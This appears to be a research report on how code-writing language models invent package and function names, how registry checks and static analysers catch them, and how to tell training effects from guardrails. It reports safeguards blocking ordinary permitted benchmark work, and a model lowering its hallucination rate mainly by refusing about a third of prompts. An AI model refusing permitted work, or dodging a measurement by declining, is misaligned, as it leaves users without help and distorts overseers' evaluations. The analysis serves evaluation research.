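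*Package utility = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Suppose the reference set contains only `dotenv`, and a model outputs `dotenv`, an unrelated real package and two invented ones. Precision is 1/4 and recall is 1, so utility is 0.40. Removing the two invented packages raises utility to 0.67. Removing all four packages also eliminates the invented ones, but it lowers utility to zero.

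The published totals suggest that self-correction suppressed some real package names. In Python, the models named 79,965 packages without a defence and 39,465 with self-correction. About 60,000 of the original names were real, so at least 20,000 mentions of real packages disappeared. Some of these were probably repeats or padding in long lists, so the loss for users may have been smaller.

Djire and colleagues found that greedy decoding had the highest utility with all five reference sets they tried, and self-correction came second overall. They do not discuss how useful the packages suggested with retrieval were, so retrieval could have the lowest hallucination rate without giving developers the best recommendations.

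The absolute scores depend heavily on the reference set. Average utility, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 15.5 with one reference package to 4.3 with ten. Models that name only a few packages cannot cover a set of ten, even if every suggestion is suitable. Also, packages with similar descriptions may not be able to do the same job.

### Allowing only names that exist

A stricter method prevents the model from writing an invalid package name. *PackMonitor* describes software that scans the model's output for install commands. When a command begins, the software checks the partial package name against a list of valid packages and blocks any next token that could not lead to a name on the list. The model can finish the name only when it exactly matches an entry.

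For example, a model asked for Google's Protocol Buffers may try to install `google-protobuf`, which is not on PyPI. The software would block the first token after which the name could no longer match any listed package. The model would then have to finish with the name of a listed package.

The method reduced the rate to zero for all five models tested, including DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, which had started at 11.6%. It added between 0.05 and 0.3 seconds per response and did not reduce scores on the HumanEval programming test. The rate is zero by design, because the software prevents models from writing unlisted names in the commands it monitors.

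The rule does not apply to names in import statements or ordinary prose. In the 2024 Spracklen test, only 7% of the models' output contained install commands, so a control limited to those commands would have missed most responses. The method also requires control over how the model selects tokens. Model providers and people running open-weight models have that control, but customers who receive only finished text do not.

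Forcing a model to choose a real package name does not ensure that it chooses the right one. A developer who needs `tabula-py` could still get `tabula`.

### Checking function calls

Once a check has confirmed that a package exists, the code can still call functions that the package does not contain. Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, built a checker for this problem:

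1. The checker reads the code without running it and extracts the imports and function calls.
2. It loads each library and lists the functions that the library really contains.
3. It compares every call with that list.
4. It replaces an unknown function with the closest spelling, or adds a missing import.

The researchers tested the checker on 200 short Python programs that GPT-5 had written for the study. Of the 161 faulty programs, it found 141 (87.6%) and repaired 124 (77.0%). It raised no false alarms on the 39 correct programs, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%.

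Most of the faults were also easier cases than invented functions. They included 110 mistyped calls, such as `pd.read_exel` for `pd.read_excel`, and 48 missing imports. Replacing a mistyped name with the most similar real one often works, but it is unlikely to fix an invented call like `np.linear_regression`, because the NumPy functions that fit a straight line to data have quite different names, such as `np.polyfit`. The checker also got some typos wrong, such as when it changed `np.arrya` to `np.array` in a program that needed `np.mean`.

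Loading a library to list its functions also runs some of the library's code. This is reasonable for NumPy but dangerous for an unfamiliar package that an attacker may have published. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a safer source for Android code, the official specification that comes with the developer tools. The specification lists public methods and leaves out internal ones, so a checker that uses it can also flag calls to methods that exist but are not meant for app developers.

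*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, which used programs that models had written for three existing benchmarks. It found nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of the responses from six older or smaller models, including GPT-4 and Gemma 2 2B. The researchers checked the code with Mypy and Pyright, two tools that look for errors in Python without running it.

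The researchers then examined 600 hallucinated responses by hand. The table shows how often at least one tool flagged a response, how often it did so for the right reason, and how often the researchers thought such a tool could find the problem.

| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Could be found in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
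| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

These figures probably understate how well the tools find invented functions, because Miranda-Pena and colleagues' definition of hallucination also includes some errors in which real functions receive the wrong type of data. More than a third of the cases in ODEX and BigCodeBench also came from unclear instructions. Still, the gap between the last two columns suggests that better tools could catch many more problems.

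Finding a problem did not guarantee a good repair. The researchers gave the Pyright reports to another model, o3-mini, to fix the code. On DS-1000, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that gave the correct answer rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%.

They also restricted three small models to valid library features while the models wrote code. On ODEX, this reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's responses that used nonexistent features from 6.0% to 4.4%, but its share of correct programs also fell, from 33.2% to 28.3%. Results on the other benchmarks varied by model, and the restriction added about 12 seconds per response. Package names are easier to control because a name only has to be on a list of valid packages, whereas a function call also needs the right options and data.

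### False claims and malicious packages

Even a perfect check on names would have missed more than half of the hallucinations in the Dasu test. Most of those used only real code but made a false claim about it, such as the memory guarantee that gpt-oss 120B attributed to Intel. To check that claim, someone would have to find the relevant passage in the processor manual and confirm that it supports the claim.

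A registry check would also approve `dotenv-vault-lite` as soon as an attacker registered it. This is why Spracklen and colleagues rejected simple registry filtering. The problem affects only a small share of names at any one time, since people registered about 1% of the invented names in Churilov's test over roughly six months.

A list of approved packages offers more protection than a live registry because newly registered packages don't appear on it automatically. But someone has to review additions, and developers may have to wait for useful new packages. An old copy of the registry also lacks new packages, and it can contain malware that attackers published before the copy was made.

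Checks can also block correct code. In the Djire test, if a check had searched only PyPI, nearly a quarter of its warnings would have been false, because Python's standard-library modules are not on PyPI. A company's private packages would cause the same problem unless the check also searched the company's registry.

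## How can the effects of training and guardrails be told apart?

A model can get a lower hallucination rate in a test by refusing more prompts. In the 2026 package test by Churilov, GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest share of responses with an invented package, but it refused almost a third of the prompts. When only answered prompts are counted, two other models had lower rates. To find out whether training or a guardrail lowered a rate, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed. Anyone with enough hardware can do this with open-weight models, but most of these comparisons on closed frontier models require the provider's records or access to the model without filters.

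### Churilov's rates without the refusals

Refusals lower the generation-level rate. Dividing by the share of prompts that a model answered removes this effect:

*Answered-prompt rate = generation-level rate ÷ (1 − share of refusals)*

For GPT-5.4-mini, that is 2.15% ÷ 0.6849, or 3.14%.

| Model | All responses | Rank | Answered prompts only | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.15% | 1 | 3.14% | 3 |
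| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.34% | 2 | 2.37% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.66% | 3 | 2.71% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.75% | 4 | 3.39% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.39% | 5 | 3.69% | 5 |

GPT-5.4-mini falls from first place to third, behind Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, while the other four models keep their order.

The number of packages in each answer also affects the answered-prompt rate. Sonnet 4.6 has a lower mention-level rate than GPT-5.4-mini (4.09% against 5.02%) but a higher answered-prompt rate. By Churilov's counts, Sonnet named about 1.06 packages per answered prompt and GPT-5.4-mini about 0.71, so a Sonnet answer had more chances to include an invented one.

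The refusals do not show that a guardrail caused them. Churilov's count of refusals also includes empty responses and the answer "none". GPT-5.4-mini may have learned in training to decline some requests, or an OpenAI filter may have stopped them. The minimal reasoning setting may have produced empty responses, and some questions may not have needed code.

The prompts that GPT-5.4-mini answered may also have been easier than the ones it refused. If it had answered everything and invented packages for 0.7% of the prompts it refused, its overall rate would have matched Haiku's 2.37%. If it had invented packages twice as often for those prompts as for the others, its overall rate would have been about 4.1%, the highest of the five. A fairer comparison would use only prompts that both models answered. Churilov offers the raw responses to verified researchers on request, so they could make this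 comparison without running the models again.

### Knowledge or caution?

A model can accept fewer invented packages because it has become better at recognising them, or because it has become more likely to reject any package name. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies this distinction to hallucination in general, which can come from missing knowledge or from answering too readily.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human perception, measures the two separately. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes an observer who says yes whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold. A model that sees a list of real and invented package names can play the same role. Let *H* be the share of real packages it accepts and *F* the share of invented ones it accepts. Then:

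*d' = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]*

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so *z* is 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about 1.64 for 95%. A higher *d'* means the model is better at telling real names from invented ones. A higher *c* means it needs more evidence before it accepts any name.

The next table shows two hypothetical models, and what happens to the first when its provider adds a control.

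| System | Real packages accepted | Invented packages accepted | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 1.4 | −0.95 |
| Model B | 80% | 29% | 1.4 | −0.14 |
| Model A with a filter that blocks one response in six at random | 79% | 50% | 0.8 | −0.41 |
| Model A with a registry check that catches 98% of invented names | 95% | 1.2% | 3.9 | 0.31 |

Model B accepts half as many invented packages as model A, but it is no better at distinguishing real packages from invented ones. It rejects packages more readily, including one in five of the real ones. A developer could get much the same result from model A by prompting it to be more cautious.

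The last two rows show why *d'* and *c* alone cannot separate training from guardrails. A safety filter that blocks responses for unrelated reasons makes the system look less knowledgeable, while a registry check makes it look far more knowledgeable although the model's weights are the same. *d'* and *c* measure changes in the delivered answers, so researchers need an experiment to find the cause.

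*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a pilot study, reports a case of caution hiding a model's knowledge. Four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI, and none labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. But when one AI message and one human message were compared at random, Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings marked the AI message as more AI-like 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was only 20% to 34%, worse than guessing. A different threshold for labelling a message as AI would therefore have helped Opus but not GPT-5.4-mini.

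### Where the formulas fail

If a model accepts every real package or rejects every invented one, *z* becomes infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses the standard correction, which adds half a response to each count and one to each total. With this correction, *d'* depends on the number of names tested. Suppose a system accepts 95% of real packages and no invented ones. With 100 names of each kind, *d'* is about 4.2, and with 1,000 of each it is about 4.9, even though the acceptance rates are the same.

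A subtler problem arises when every model accepts nearly all the real items. *H* then hardly varies, so *d'* and *c* both rise as *F* falls. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had this problem and could not separate discrimination from bias. The impossible-request test by Dasu and colleagues would have it too, because the models almost never refused the solvable requests used as controls, which were too easy to show differences in caution. A better package test would include real but obscure packages that a cautious model might reject.

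The simple formulas also assume that a model's evidence is equally spread out for real and invented items. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this on factual questions with three small open-weight models and found unequal spreads in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature. The spreads were more unequal in the two models trained to follow instructions than in the base model. Unequal spreads can cause *d'* to change when a model merely becomes more cautious, which could mislead a study of post-training in particular.

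Researchers can avoid this by collecting confidence ratings and checking how well the model ranks real names above invented ones at every threshold. Or they can ask the model to pick the one real package from four names. Caution has little effect on this score because the model can't abstain.

Changing a model's temperature is a poor substitute for changing only its caution, because temperature also changes the answers. When Cacioli raised it from 0.1 to 2.0, caution increased as expected, but the base model's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

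### One model before and after training

Researchers can isolate the effect of post-training by comparing a base model with its post-trained version, since both have the same size and pretraining. If they run both models themselves, no provider's filter can affect the results.

Laubrock compared the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on two tasks. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training lowered *d'*, a measure of how well they distinguished the two, by 0.34 on average. When they judged whether a negated statement was true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. In both tasks, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could identify the right answer well, even where the models' own answers were poor. Post-training had therefore mainly changed how the models used information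 they already had.

Neither task involved software, but the method would suit package names. Researchers could give both versions the same list of real and invented names and compare their answers with those of a classifier that reads the model's internal state. If the classifier identifies invented names that the model accepts, the model is failing to use its knowledge, and more package data in pretraining may not help. Base models often ignore instructions, so a short question with two possible answers, scored by the probability of each, is fairer to them than a request for a whole program.

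A more precise version of this design changes only one part of the training. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages the model now tended to label human messages as AI and AI messages as human. A coding model trained to spot invented Python packages could similarly get worse at judging Rust packages, so the test should include languages that the training left out.

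Further training can also change a model's knowledge and caution at the same time. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B in two ways. Training it on facts lowered its accuracy from 16.7% to 8.5%. Training it to abstain taught it to say "I don't know", but only 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate, and it still answered many questions it should have declined. Reporting only the number of wrong answers would have hidden both problems.

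### Two sizes from one recipe

To isolate the effect of model size, researchers need two models that differ in size but were trained the same way. The closest example in software is Dasu and colleagues' comparison of gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, which both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests.

That tie is weaker evidence than it looks because each model answered only 270 requests. The 95% interval for each rate runs from 40% to just over 50%. A difference would have to be about ten to twelve percentage points or more for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the larger model were five points better, the two would often still appear tied.

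This design can show what size adds under one recipe, but not why two companies' models differ, because their data and post-training differ too.

### The same weights in two places

A downloaded model comes without the provider's filters. Comparing the same open weights run locally and through the provider's service therefore separates learned behaviour from the effects of the service's controls, provided everything else is equal.

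The clearest examples concern political censorship. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, censored little when they ran it locally but much more on its official web interface. The extra censorship evidently came from the service. By contrast, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI, a testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, found censorship in DeepSeek's models when it ran their weights locally. This suggests that DeepSeek had trained the censorship into the models.

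A study that uses only hosted services can't separate the effects of training from those of guardrails. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes this limitation in its own results. Some sensitive prompts to Qwen3 Max led to an error before the model could answer, which points to a filter. But when a hosted model wrote out a refusal, the results didn't show whether it came from the model's weights or the service.

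Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for invented packages. It would need careful preparation, because a hosted model can differ from a local copy in other ways. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists differences in safety controls, context length, numerical precision and speed among companies that host the same open-weight model. *API-TAIL* (2026) examined 36 hosted versions of Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it and found that ten used weights compressed to about four bits, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature.

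Any of these could change how often a model invents packages, even without a filter. The researchers should therefore use the same precision, system prompt and temperature for both copies, and test them on the same days. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) says that customers cannot directly verify the model name a hosted service gives, and proposes comparing the service's output with that of a trusted local copy. This check works best with harmless prompts, which no filter should affect. If the outputs differ on those, something besides the filter has changed.

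### The same weights under different filters

Anthropic comes closest to offering a filter that customers can switch off. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have identical weights, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and is open only to vetted users. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a terminal. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

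paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that none of the benchmark's 66 tasks is about cybersecurity, so the filter was interrupting work it was not meant to stop. paddo calls the gap real because the standard error is about two points per model. That is slightly too confident. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, and a gap of 5.1 would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. Anthropic has better evidence for its explanation, since it can see which tasks its safeguards interrupted.

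The size of the effect depends on how testers count interventions, as it did with Fable 5's scores in the Vals AI tests. On two other benchmarks, according to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

According to paddo, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests addressed to Fable 5.1 in one of Anthropic's security tests. An outside tester who ignored these fallbacks would have measured almost only Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. A guardrail can therefore undo a refusal learned in training. The same could happen in coding if a filter sent a request containing a fake package name to an older model that was less likely to question it.

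These scores measure completed tasks and safety, not hallucination. A direct test would give Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the same package prompts, but there seems to be no published result. Access is one obstacle, and DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* noted that independent evaluations of the earlier Mythos 5 were not available at launch. Mythos also still has some guardrails, since Anthropic describes the safeguards on Mythos 5 as lifted only in some areas.

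Outsiders can sometimes use a change in a filter instead. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed the safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. Anyone who had run a set of biology prompts before the change could have run them again afterwards and compared the results. The change would spoil a study that ran from July to September without recording dates. Comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 has a similar flaw, because the weights are different and Anthropic also allowed the newer model to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

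### Controls and stated penalties

Solvable control tasks expose models that refuse everything, and they can also reveal hallucination in ordinary work. If a model hallucinates on the controls, its failures are not limited to trick questions. In the Dasu test, the models hallucinated on 5% of the controls overall. The rate was 16% for CodeLlama 7B and zero for several others, including Gemma 4 31B. Models that did badly on the impossible requests tended to do badly on the controls too.

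Controls are just as useful for testing a filter. If a new filter reduces invented packages but blocks the same share of controls, it is probably blocking responses regardless of whether the packages exist.

Stating a penalty for wrong answers tests how much a model can control its guessing. Changing the penalty does not change the model's weights and should not change a filter, so any difference in abstention comes from how the trained model responds to the instruction. Jackson and colleagues found that models attempted most questions in AA-Omniscience despite its warning against guessing. The lowest attempt rate among the 36 models was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

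A stronger test, along the lines Kalai and colleagues propose, would ask each model the same questions under several penalties for wrong answers. Suppose that with no penalty, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 wrongly and abstains on ten. If a three-point penalty leaves it with 50 correct answers and ten wrong ones, it has dropped a sixth of its correct answers and two-thirds of its wrong ones, so it can partly distinguish doubtful answers from reliable ones. If it ends up with 40 correct and 20 wrong, it has dropped a third of each, so it is abstaining at random.

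*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* reports a related experiment on harmful requests, in which changing the system prompt had a larger effect on how readily models refused than on how well they separated safe requests from unsafe ones. If the same holds for packages, an instruction to be careful would mostly make a model reject more names, both real and nonexistent. A lower *c* means more refusals in that study, where the positive response is refusal, but fewer rejections for packages, where the positive response is acceptance.

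### Crossing model, filter and tools

Testing one change at a time can still give the wrong answer, because the benefit of a filter depends on how often the model makes errors the filter can catch. A crossed experiment tests every combination of training and guardrails.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) used a small experiment of this kind to test GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o with an instruction to abstain, an outside gate that blocked unsupported answers, both, or neither. With neither, the models hallucinated on 30% to 50% of the questions. The gate alone reduced this to 18% to 24%. The instruction alone reduced it to zero for the two GPT-4o models and 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both together reduced it to 0% to 4%.

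The instruction looks better than the gate only if the controls are ignored. It made the two GPT-4o models abstain on 10% of the questions they could have answered, while the gate caused no such mistakes. The instruction's effect also varied more between models. In a separate test where the models should always have abstained, GPT-3.5 Turbo did so only 62% of the time with the instruction, while every model did so 98% to 100% of the time with the gate.

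That study changed the prompt and the guardrail but did not retrain anything. For invented packages, a fuller experiment could work as follows:

1. Take an open-weight coding model and make a second version by training it further to avoid invented packages, for example with adaptive unlearning.
2. Write new programming requests that no model could have seen in training. Include requests that need obscure real packages, requests that name fake ones and requests that need no package at all.
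3. Give every request to both versions with a registry check off and on, and with a terminal and web search off and on. Two versions, two filter settings and two tool settings make eight conditions.
4. Save the model's output before the filter acts, every tool call, the filter's decision and the final answer.
5. Look up every package name on the same day and compare the conditions.

Adding a safety filter as a third filter setting would bring the total to twelve conditions and directly test whether such filters affect invented packages. Nobody seems to have published either version of the experiment.

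The saved output would let researchers see what the filter removed from each response, but they would still need runs with the filter off. An agent takes different steps after it receives an error from a registry check, so its later output no longer shows what it would have done without the check.

Churilov's single category for refusals would not be enough here. The log should separate at least these outcomes:

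| What the log shows | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| The model wrote a refusal or admitted that it did not know | Training, or an instruction in the prompt |
| The service returned an error before the model answered | A filter on the input |
| The model produced output that the user never received | A filter on the output |
| A different model answered | Fallback |
| The model reached its length limit without answering | The test's settings |
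| The model answered correctly without any package | None of these, and it should count as an answer |

Some filter errors are easy to see, but the same request does not always trigger them. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), two of six providers rejected long prompts made of ordinary encyclopedia text. Moonshot's filter passed one request twice, then blocked it ten times in a row. The researchers therefore counted a single block as real but treated a text as safe only after three passes in a row.

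The rule for counting such errors should also be set before the test. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected four requests to its GPT-6 Luna model as possible policy violations. Under their original rules, the researchers resent each request, and all four received valid answers. They later changed the rule to count any further rejection as a refusal without resending the request. Either rule is defensible, but switching between them after seeing the results could change a model's refusal rate.

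### Sharing the credit

Suppose the crossed experiment gave these rates of delivered answers with an invented package, without tools:

| Version | No registry check | Registry check |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 1% |
| Retrained model | 4% | 0.4% |

Training lowers the rate by 6 points without the check but by only 0.6 points with it. The check lowers the rate by 9 points in the original model and by 3.6 points in the retrained one. The total fall of 9.6 points can't be split between them in a single way, because the effect of each depends on whether the other is already in place.

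The proportions are steadier. Training removes 60% of the inventions with or without the check, and the check removes 90% from either version. When effects multiply like this, logarithms divide the credit in the same way whichever step comes first:

*Share due to training = ln(10 ÷ 4) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 0.4) = 0.92 ÷ 3.22 ≈ 28%*

The check accounts for the other 72%. Real effects may not simply multiply. A model trained to avoid obvious inventions might still produce made-up names that an attacker has registered, and the check would then catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Only the four separate rates would show this, so it makes sense to publish them alongside any single figure for how the credit is split.

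### How many requests?

Frontier models invent packages so rarely that small tests cannot separate them. The approximation used earlier for a Terraform test also applies here. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 5% from one of 4%, at the 5% significance level, researchers need:

*7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 6,700 independent observations per group*

Detecting a smaller gap takes far more responses. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had generation-level rates of 2.34% and 2.75% in Churilov's test. By the same formula, detecting that difference takes about 23,000 responses per model, and Churilov had almost 40,000.

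A crossed experiment uses responses efficiently because researchers can pool the four conditions with the registry check and compare them with the four without it. About 1,700 requests in each of the eight conditions would give the necessary 6,700 on each side. Researchers would need about four times as many responses in total, roughly 54,000 instead of 13,500, to detect a one-point difference in how much the check helps each version.

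All these figures assume independent observations, and repeated answers to one request are not independent. In the Dasu test, differences between requests explained 34% of the variation. If answers to the same package request were correlated to that degree, taking *m* answers from each would multiply the required number of responses by:

*1 + (m − 1) × 0.34*

With ten answers per request, the factor is about 4.1, so each group would need about 27,000 responses from 2,700 requests, instead of 6,700 requests with one answer each. Writing more requests is usually better than repeating the same ones. Counting every package name as a separate observation causes the same problem.

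The correlation helps when both groups answer the same requests, because researchers can then compare the two answers to each request and largely cancel out its difficulty. With a correlation of 0.34, about 4,500 shared requests would be enough to tell 5% from 4%. The correlation for package prompts may be higher or lower, so researchers should first measure it in a small pilot.

### Who can run these comparisons?

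| Comparison | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Base and post-trained versions | Anyone, if the developer released both | The provider |
| Two sizes from one recipe | Anyone, if the developer has described the recipe | Outsiders can test both sizes but can't confirm that the recipe was the same |
| Local and hosted copies | Anyone with enough hardware | The provider |
| Filter off and on | Anyone, with a filter of their own | The provider, and partly its vetted customers |
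| Solvable controls | Anyone | Anyone |
| Stated penalties | Anyone | Anyone |

For a closed model, outsiders can measure how often the product delivers an invented package, how cautious it is, and how it responds to controls and penalties. They can also record errors and fallbacks that the service discloses. But they can't tell whether a drop in invented packages comes from better training or from a registry check that the service doesn't disclose.

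A provider could separate the effects of training and guardrails without publishing its model's weights by running a fixed set of new prompts and reporting how many of the model's original answers contained an invented package, how many of those the provider's checks blocked or corrected, how many requests another model answered, and how many invented packages reached the user. Independent testers with temporary access to the unfiltered model could then repeat a sample of the prompts to confirm the counts.
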